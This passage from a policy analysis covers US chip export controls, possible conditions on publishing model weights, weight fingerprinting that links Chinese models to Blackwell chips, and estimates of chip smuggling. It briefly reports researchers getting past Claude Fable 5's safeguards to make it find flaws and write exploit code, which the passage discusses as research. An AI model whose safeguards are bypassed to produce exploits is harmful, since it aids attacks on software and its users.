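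The rule exempted open-weight models regardless of training compute. A developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model to one company in India, but could have published the same model worldwide without one. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model, so more closed models would have become exempt as open-weight models improved. This makes sense if the purpose is to keep secrets, since guarding a model is pointless when anyone can download an equally good one. But the rule gave developers no reason to keep their weights closed, and a company could have avoided the licensing paperwork by publishing them.

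The rule's security terms were meant to prevent theft. Data centres could apply for approval to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, and both the owner and the operator had to qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists requirements for cybersecurity, ownership, supply chains and staff. Approved data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for cloud services that hold its unclassified data. They also had to accept audits, report to BIS and disclose business ties to the governments and armed forces of embargoed countries. These terms would have made it harder for an outsider to steal weights from these data centres and post them online, but the owner of the weights could still have published them.

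The BIS rule also applied US law to closed weights above the threshold that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips. To receive chips without a licence, companies in partner countries had to promise not to rent a customer from outside those countries enough of them to train a controlled model. An exporter could thus impose terms on a cloud company and, through it, on its customers.

None of this took effect in practice. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, BIS's head told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The November 2026 rule that puts limits on renting to Chinese companies also formally removed the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

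### Eighteen days of licences for Claude

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could restrict a model without a published rule. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for something the general rules don't cover. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either version, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

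Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

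On 26 June the government let a set of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to find and fix security problems itself, tell officials about malicious use and help write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

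The government can evidently use a licence requirement to get promises about how a company releases a model. But this worked because Anthropic runs the models on servers it controls and could cut off access. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter of 12 June would have achieved almost nothing. Any condition on open weights has to bind the developer before it publishes them, and ideally before it gets the chips.

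### A draft release condition

A government that wanted such a condition could add a term like this to a chip licence or require cloud providers to include it in their contracts:

> The buyer will not publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if any of the training used these chips, unless an approved laboratory has found that the model would not substantially help users build weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. This duty lasts for five years after training ends. The buyer must include the same term in any contract to rent out the chips or transfer the weights.

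Under Belfield's plan, developers accept regulation in return for chips. The draft is narrower because it would still let a developer sell access to the model without asking permission.

The draft ties the duty to training compute because a developer can estimate compute in advance. The condition would probably cover Kimi K3, but it would not cover DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which is at a quarter of the threshold.

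A bigger weakness is that the condition applies only to models trained on the licensed chips. A developer could use those chips for experiments and synthetic data, which usually take most of its compute, then train the published model entirely on other machines. It would get most of the benefit of the licensed chips without triggering the condition. Violations would also be hard to prove, because BIS would have to show which chips were used to train the model.

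The government could instead forbid a buyer to publish any model above the threshold, whatever chips it was trained on. This would be much easier to check, since BIS would only have to look for the model online. But a developer would give up the right to publish any of its large models in return for a single shipment, and might decide not to buy the chips.

**Who judges the model?** BIS knows about chips and customs but has no obvious expertise in testing language models. The Commerce Department does have a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examined Fable 5's safeguards in June. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the two bodies released their findings on 23 July, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*.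 Outside testers can therefore finish at least a preliminary assessment before the weights come out.

The findings would not have settled whether Moonshot should publish K3's weights. K3 never gained full control of its target in the 41 browser tests, while the best closed models did so in about 20. But it completed the longer attack scenario once, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Someone would have to decide how much ability should rule out publication, and people could easily disagree about what the draft means by "substantially help".

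The Fable 5 case shows how sharp such disagreements can be. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including weaker models of its own and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government shut down a model over something that many others could do. A Chinese developer would have even less reason to trust an American body to judge its models, because American companies that sell access to closed models would profit if that body stopped it from publishing a free rival. Chinese developers might find an international laboratory more acceptable, though Beijing could forbid them to submit models to any foreign tester.

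The duty not to publish weights would last five years. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a run that takes 2,000 chips today would take about eight by the end of that period, and forbidding the original developer to publish would then achieve very little. The draft could borrow from the AI Diffusion Rule and end the duty as soon as someone publishes an equally capable model. That would be fair to the developer, but it would also let a single publisher outside the system release everyone else from their promises.

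The draft requires the developer to pass on the duty not to publish, so a company that buys the weights would have to accept it too. But the contract wouldn't bind people who never signed it. A thief or a former employee with a copy could post the weights without breaching it, though they might break the law. The Diffusion Rule would have handled this better for closed weights, because its control came from the chips and applied to whoever held the weights, but BIS has now removed it.

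Once a developer publishes weights, the US government can't get them back. It can fine the exporter or the buyer, put the developer on the Entity List and refuse further licences. The maximum civil fine under US export law can reach twice the value of the transaction, but the United States would struggle to collect it from a company with no American assets.

The main remaining penalty is cutting off future supply, which deters a developer only while it needs more chips from the same source. A company that has already received 5,700 H200s can do a training run like V4-Pro's every two months for as long as the chips last. Exporters could deliver chips in small batches to keep some leverage, but a buyer would be reluctant to build a data centre it might not be able to fill.

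### What a cloud provider can add

A cloud provider could forbid publishing weights in its contracts without waiting for a government to act. If it learned of a planned release early enough, it could ask a court to block the release. After a release, it could end the service and sue for damages, but by then the developer would have the weights and might not need the provider.

A technical limit would be stronger than a contractual promise. The provider could keep the weights inside its data centre and restrict how fast data leaves. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. Copying them out would take about seven hours at one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second it would take a month, which would give the provider time to notice. Replies to users are mostly text and need far less capacity, so the developer could still serve a moderate number of customers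 from the same data centre.

Few open-weight developers would accept such an arrangement voluntarily, because they want to take their weights with them. A provider that insisted on it would mostly be sending customers to its competitors, unless the law required competitors to do the same.

### Legal authority and published information

BIS has much clearer authority to attach conditions to chip exports than to license models. Nobody disputes that advanced chips fall under export law, and BIS routinely puts conditions on licences. It made the H200 rule final without first seeking public comment, as the 2018 export control law allows. It could add a condition on releasing weights just as quickly, and a later administration could remove it the same way.

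The June letter to Anthropic had a weaker basis. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considers several parts of this new:

- The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
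- It treated access over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's own earlier opinions.
- It used a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to require licences for foreigners everywhere.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing partly that the government had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could strengthen the basis for future controls by publishing technical criteria for the models that concern it. BIS could use a temporary category that export law provides for newly controlled items.

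US export rules generally don't cover technology or software that has been published without restrictions on further sharing. If BIS required a licence to export a set of weights, the developer could try to avoid the requirement by publishing them. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for open weights is consistent with this principle.

BIS has made exceptions, however. Since 2020, for example, it has controlled the online posting of certain computer files that let a machine make gun parts. It could try to write a similar exception for dangerous weights. A condition in a chip licence may avoid the problem, because the buyer agrees to it in return for the chips and BIS doesn't have to claim authority over the published file.

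### Free speech

The constitutional objection is strongest for American developers. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in a case about encryption exports that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is unclear whether it also protects weights. If it does, a rule requiring official approval before publication would be hard to defend, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that restrain speech in advance. The government can't avoid this problem simply by calling the rule a condition on a benefit. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not use funding conditions to control what American organisations say outside the funded programme.

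A developer operating in China probably couldn't challenge a release condition on free-speech grounds, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. American researchers who wanted to download its model might bring such a challenge, since the First Amendment also protects a right to receive information.

An export licence condition would therefore be easiest to defend legally when applied to the developers it is most likely to reach. It would not bind American publishers such as Meta, which doesn't need an export licence to buy chips for a data centre in Ohio, so BIS would have no licence to attach the condition to. To bind Meta, Congress would have to pass a domestic law, and the courts would then have to decide whether weights are speech.

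### Would customers go elsewhere?

A company that sells access to a closed model could accept a condition against publishing weights without changing its plans, while a company whose business depends on open weights would look for another supplier. BIS could therefore end up with promises mostly from developers that never meant to publish. Any real effect would come from depriving open-weight developers of chips, which ordinary export controls already do.

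How many developers would switch suppliers to avoid a ban on publishing weights depends on their alternatives. A developer that can rent from a cloud provider without the ban, or buy adequate chips from a Chinese maker, has little reason to accept it. If every major supplier imposed the ban, developers would have to choose between publishing their weights and staying near the frontier.

America's allies would be hard to persuade. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and US partners. The June letter gave those partners another reason for caution, because businesses and government users in their countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that smaller countries guard against a repeat with open-weight models, negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional computing. A government that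 follows this advice is unlikely to help the United States reduce the supply of open-weight models.

### Public computing that requires openness

Some governments set conditions that favour publication instead. The US Department of Energy lets scientists use its research facilities, including its supercomputers, without charge if they intend to publish their results. Users who want to keep their results private must pay the full cost. This rule covers research findings, so a scientist can often satisfy it by publishing a paper without the weights.

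In 2024, four companies won a total of 8 million GPU-hours on public supercomputers through the European Union's Large AI Grand Challenge. In return, the EU expected them to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings.

A duty to publish weights is much easier to enforce than a duty not to publish them. The funder can check whether the weights are online and hold back the next allocation until they are, and a developer that misses the deadline can still comply. A developer that breaks a promise not to publish can't repair the damage, and it could do so even after keeping the promise for years.

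So far, conditions that require developers to publish weights and conditions that forbid it have rarely applied to the same models. Each European winner received about 2 million GPU-hours. Even on H100s, which are faster than the chips in those supercomputers, this would provide about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold in the draft condition. A grant four times as large could require a developer to publish a model that a chip licence forbade it to publish. Public funders could avoid this by making publication the default but letting a developer withhold the weights if independent tests found the model too dangerous.

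## Which chips trained DeepSeek's open models?

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until October 2023. It probably trained V4, released in April 2026, on Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. Nobody has reported such a licence. V4 is therefore DeepSeek's first major release to test whether the United States can keep its best chips from a developer that publishes weights. DeepSeek might have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips abroad, and the public evidence does not show which.

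### What each answer would mean

DeepSeek has published strong models while under chip controls, but this counts against the controls in different ways depending on the chips it used.

| If DeepSeek trained on | What follows for the controls |
|---|---|
| Chips it bought before they were restricted | The rules came too late or set the threshold too high. The case reveals little about enforcement |
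| Restricted chips smuggled into China | The ban leaks, but DeepSeek still wanted American chips, so better enforcement could hurt it |
| Restricted chips rented abroad | The rules had a gap, which BIS narrowed in November 2026 |
| Chinese chips | DeepSeek has a substitute, and better enforcement would achieve little |

At their most effective, the controls prevent a developer from getting the chips it needs to train a frontier model, which leaves no model to examine. DeepSeek attracts attention because it succeeded, so its case can show that a way around the controls exists, but not how many other companies failed to find one.

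### Chips from before the ban

High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that financed DeepSeek, amassed 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2021, according to The Edge Singapore. That was a year before the first controls. If the GPUs were A100s running at 35 per cent utilisation, they could have finished V3's main training run in about five weeks and V4-Pro's in about three and a half months. Both runs would probably have taken longer in practice, because A100s have less memory and slower connections than newer chips. Still, a ban on new sales works slowly against a company that already has thousands of chips.

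DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. If it bought them before October 2023, the sale broke no export rules, and DeepSeek could keep using the chips after sales ended. It published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It made R1 by training V3's base model further with reinforcement learning, so that the model would reason at length before answering.

Nvidia's records support the H800 account. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican head of the House China committee, to the Commerce Secretary. Citing the records, Moolenaar attributed R1's performance to what Nvidia called "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. By his account, Nvidia helped DeepSeek get more out of a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits.

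V3 and R1 are therefore evidence that the October 2022 rule failed, because it allowed H800 exports to China. DeepSeek may have had all the chips it needed by the time the stricter rules came in October 2023, so the models are not evidence that those rules failed too.

### Was V4 trained on Huawei chips?

DeepSeek was less open about V4's hardware. The abstract and introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* name no training chip. They mention that multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one is no faster on "existing hardware" than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. This is true both of Blackwell chips, which can handle 4-bit numbers directly, and of older chips that first convert them to 8 bits, so the remark doesn't identify which chips DeepSeek used.

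Several press reports linked V4 to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. According to a Reuters story carried by Virginia Business, DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks before the release to tune its software for the model, but did not offer Nvidia and AMD the same chance. But chipmakers do this kind of tuning to make a finished model run well for users, so it is not evidence of which chips trained V4.

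*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) reports that Huawei chips were used to refine a DeepSeek model, which suggests post-training rather than the main training run. It also reports that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded at running models but still struggle with the harder job of training them.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also seems to have been waiting for suitable Huawei chips. He told investors that Huawei could start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He probably meant the fourth quarter of 2026, in which case deliveries would begin at least five months after V4 came out. DeepSeek may have used Huawei chips for some of the work on V4, but there is no good evidence that it used them for most of it.

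### The allegations before V4's release

Claims that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips appeared months before V4 was released. In December 2025, The Information reported that smugglers had supplied DeepSeek through countries where Nvidia could lawfully sell the chips. Data centres there reportedly installed the chips, and after server companies had inspected the sites, the machines were taken apart and shipped to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) notes that the story relied on unnamed sources.

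In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing the model, but would not say how the government got its information or how DeepSeek got the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment.

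The two reports may not be independent, because both relied on unnamed people who could have seen the same intelligence. The government was also deciding whether to let DeepSeek buy H200s, so officials may have had a reason to publicise the claim. Nobody outside the government could check it until V4's weights came out.

### How starting values reveal a chip

The first technical evidence came on 12 November 2026 from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit research group Unemployment Labs. DePue used only the developers' published weights.

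Before training begins, a program fills the model with random-looking numbers. They come from a pseudorandom number generator, which always produces the same numbers from the same starting input, called the seed. Engineers use this to repeat an experiment exactly.

A chip fills billions of positions quickly by dividing the work among parallel threads. In PyTorch, a widely used program for training models, a large enough job uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores (Owen 2026, *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*), so chips with more cores use more threads.

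| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Each thread has its own list of numbers, which depends on the seed. The threads fill one position each, in order, and then start again from the first thread. With positions and threads numbered from 0, and *T* threads in total, position *p* gets its number from

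thread *p* mod *T*, at place ⌊*p* ÷ *T*⌋ + 1 on that thread's list

At position 300,000, for example, an H800 uses the second number from thread 29,664, because every thread has already supplied one. A B200 has more threads, so it uses the first number from thread 300,000. The same seed therefore puts many of the same numbers in different places, depending on the number of cores.

Training changes most weights too much for anyone to read the arrangement directly. But a language model has a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and the rows for reserved tokens that never appear in the training text can keep their starting values almost exactly. Many other weights keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values.

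DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these traces, then tested that combination, without adjusting it, on weights the search had not used. Both V4 models matched Blackwell, V4-Flash with the 148-core layout and V4-Pro with the 152-core layout. V3 matched Hopper, as expected.

### Could the match be a mistake?

Anyone who tries trillions of combinations will find some that match well by luck. Statisticians use sigma, or standard deviations, to measure how far a result stands above ordinary random variation. With a normally distributed score, luck alone should produce a result above 7.3 sigma about once in 6 trillion tries. Unemployment Labs uses a slightly more cautious threshold of about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of its six Blackwell models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test it reports reached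 20, so luck can't explain these results.

A high sigma does not rule out a systematic error, because some other chip or program might arrange the numbers in the same way. DePue therefore tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12 per cent. The most relevant test for the Blackwell readings is Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia says it used the GB200 for one phase of training, and the weights have the expected 152-core layout.

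DePue also tried to recreate the starting values on real chips. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* that a B300 running standard PyTorch closely reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows from V4-Flash, with correlations above 0.99, and that 445 of them matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. A GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

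The one other explanation DePue found is AMD's MI300X, which also needs a licence for China and can imitate either Blackwell layout if configured to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. But AMD and Nvidia chips give slightly different results for one of the calculations involved. DePue found 377 values in V4-Flash where the two should differ. Nvidia's result matched the published weights in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

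That test was inconclusive for the other five models, including V4-Pro, so the evidence for V4-Pro is somewhat weaker than for the smaller model DeepSeek released at the same time. DePue still considers AMD chips very unlikely, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious reason. It would also be strange for DeepSeek to have trained the smaller model on Blackwells and V4-Pro on oddly configured AMD chips.

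DePue has published code and samples of the weights so that others can repeat some of the tests. Antipov wrote on 16 November that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings. None of the companies whose models matched Blackwell appears to have responded publicly.

### DeepSeek was not alone

Three other Chinese developers switched from Hopper to Blackwell in 2026, according to the same analysis.

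| Developer | Latest earlier model matching Hopper | First main model matching Blackwell | Kind of Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | B200 or B300 for Flash; GB200 or GB300 for Pro |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |

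The sixth Blackwell model is Kimi K3.1-Pro, from November. It has the same seed as K3 and may just be K3 with more post-training, so it should not count as separate evidence of a large training run.

The method can miss newer chips when a model is built on older weights, because the model can keep the older fingerprint whatever chips its developer used for later training. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, posted six weeks before K3, consists mostly of weights from the Hopper era, with a small added part that matches the B200 or B300. DeepSeek built R1 and V3.2 on V3, so their weights don't rule out the use of Blackwells in post-training.

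The newest readable models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in it. These results suggest that not every large Chinese developer had switched to Blackwell, but they don't rule out the use of restricted chips. The H100 has needed a licence since 2022, and its fingerprint is identical to the H800's. A company could also create the starting weights on Hopper and then train on Blackwell.

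### The case against Moonshot

US officials have been more specific about Moonshot than about DeepSeek. In July 2026, days after Moonshot announced K3, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's model. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia answered requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

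BIS then confirmed that it was formally investigating whether companies such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips, as Schwartz reported for The Information. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, says the company also got around Chinese import controls. A Chinese developer that used Blackwells may therefore have reason to hide it from the Chinese government as well as the American one.

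K3's weights fit Kratsios's claim well. The White House named the GB300 in July, and four months later DePue found a layout in them that only the GB200 and GB300 normally produce. But the weights would look the same whether Moonshot created them on servers it bought or servers it rented in Thailand.

Financing documents seen by Bloomberg suggest that Nvidia Blackwell chips are in China. The documents describe a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 B300 servers in the western city of Qingyang for about $65 million (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Bloomberg put the price at roughly 350 per cent above the American rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

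Even if the documents are genuine, those servers did not produce K3. Moonshot signed the deal in August, after K3's release, and the B300 has 148 cores rather than 152. The cluster would also be small, with 256 chips if each server held the usual eight.

### Where were DeepSeek's Blackwells?

The fingerprint identifies the kind of chip that created a model's starting weights. DeepSeek could have then trained the model on a different kind of chip, but this is unlikely because the training program usually creates the starting weights on the same machines it trains on. A company that wanted to hide its Blackwells would also have created the weights on an old chip and trained on the new ones, rather than the reverse.

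Whether anyone broke US law depends on facts that the weights don't contain.

| Where the Blackwells were | Did the supplier need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| In China | Yes |
| Abroad, in a data centre owned by a company headquartered in China | Yes, since November 2023 |
| Abroad, rented from a company with no Chinese parent | Generally no, until 19 November 2026 |

For DeepSeek, only the unnamed official and The Information's unnamed sources place the chips in China. DePue's work makes their claims more credible, because they had described DeepSeek as a Blackwell user before anyone could examine V4's weights. But it doesn't prove they were right about the location, since someone who knew only that DeepSeek had rented Blackwells somewhere could have guessed that the chips were in China.

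DeepSeek also trained the two V4 models on different kinds of Blackwell machine. A company might end up with such a mixture by taking whatever smugglers could find or by renting from two cloud providers. Both kinds of machine could also have been in the same building.

Estimates of how many chips DeepSeek used are even less certain. Antipov puts DePue's figure for V4-Pro at about 3,000 chips, while the table on the Unemployment Labs site lists 2,000 to 2,500.

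This method may not work for long. A developer who has read DePue's report can create the starting weights on a Hopper chip or an ordinary processor, or overwrite the unused rows before publication. The official who spoke to Reuters expected DeepSeek to remove such traces from V4, but it evidently either didn't try or didn't know about this one. A Hopper match in a future model will be weaker evidence about its developer's hardware than a match in a model published before November 2026.

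### Which releases test the controls?

V3 and R1 test only the October 2022 rule, so V4 is a better test of the current controls. As of April 2026, BIS had never allowed Blackwell sales to Chinese companies without a license, yet DeepSeek almost certainly had access to Blackwells and probably trained both V4 models on them. Limiting publication through chip controls works only if authorities can withhold the chips. In this case they didn't, whether because smugglers evaded the ban or because the ban left renting legal.

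V4 offers some support for another part of that argument, the claim that restricted chips have no adequate substitute. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells reveals a "massive shortfall" of Chinese AI chips. American chips carried legal and political risks, so DeepSeek had reason to avoid Blackwells if Huawei's chips were nearly as good. But its choice shows only that it preferred Blackwells, perhaps because they were faster.

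DeepSeek may not have needed Blackwell chips to train V4. The cluster that trained V3 could have completed V4-Pro's main run in about five and a half months. Experiments and post-training would have taken a lot more computing, so V4 would have come out later or been less polished. Perfect enforcement of the Blackwell ban might therefore have slowed V4 without preventing it.

The case also affects whether conditions in chip licences could stop buyers from publishing weights. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued to Reuters that companies willing to violate export controls would not respect conditions against military use either. The same doubt applies to a promise not to publish weights, but less strongly if DeepSeek rented its Blackwells legally, because it would then have used a gap in the rules without breaking them.

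No DeepSeek release yet shows whether the limit on renting chips that took effect in November 2026 works. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence, and preparing a model for release can take months after its main training run. A DeepSeek model published in the spring of 2027 could therefore still have been trained on Blackwells that the company rented before the deadline.

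## Are smuggled chips and chips rented abroad enough for a frontier training run?

Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad could each supply many times the computing power used to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose main run needed the equivalent of about 5,700 H100s for two months. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China, and Chinese companies appear to rent at least as much abroad. A training run as large as those for the largest closed models would take roughly 20 to 60 per cent of either supply, gathered in one place. Nobody has reported a smuggled cluster that big, but ByteDance has arranged to rent one about half that size.

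### How much have smugglers brought into China?

Researchers have to extrapolate the number of smuggled chips from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate covers only chips that are physically in China.

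Epoch AI estimated this total in two ways. One starts outside China, with court documents and press reports about chips that left the legal supply chain. These allegations add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers adjusted this number upwards for undetected smuggling, and downwards for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived. This gave a median estimate of 530,000.

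The other estimate starts with the dealers who sell the chips inside China, where such sales are legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It made a similar calculation for 2025 and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

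The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The central figure draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. Averaging the two estimates gives a narrower range than either alone. The narrower range is reasonable if their errors have different causes, but both estimates rely partly on the same newspaper investigations.

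Earlier estimates were lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, gave a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling would have supplied about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

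These three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model. A single new case can also change an estimate a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of a large diversion scheme.

### The cases behind the numbers

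Two cases make up nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 | 111,000 | US criminal investigation |
| Aperia, a Singaporean company | 10,000 | 10,000 | Executive has pleaded not guilty |
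| Nine smaller cases | 19,000 | 18,000 | From press reports to a plea deal |

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that had no room for them, and that most went on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, all from April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes in its model that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth was diverted.

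The Megaspeed figure is much less certain. It comes from Bloomberg, which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia didn't count. Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing in general terms and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the census found all 50,000, the alleged total would fall by about two-fifths.

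Three governments have looked into Megaspeed, and none has publicly established where the chips are. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

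*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a less flattering account from the New York Times. The two departments issued their statement to correct "inaccurate information" in the press, but they didn't identify the reports they meant (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026).

Singapore's police decided in February 2026 that they did not have enough evidence against Megaspeed's former chief executive, but they are still investigating the company and six other people. They had asked for information about Supermicro in 2025 and received little help, according to Koh's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (2026). In November, Malaysia's trade ministry began checking whether a local Megaspeed unit had re-exported chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia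 probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)).

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). Its prosecutors can act only if someone broke Singaporean law, for example by lying to a supplier about where servers would go. They have done so in a separate case that includes the Aperia executive, who pleaded not guilty (Hess, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, 2026). They charged four companies in July (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). On 13 November they charged a fifth individual, over 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). If each server held the usual eight chips, this defendant's charges involve about 7,300 chips, which would be more than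 enough for V4-Pro's run if they were H100s.

The United States has charged 17 people in six investigations under the current administration, but smuggling is profitable enough to attract replacements. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year.

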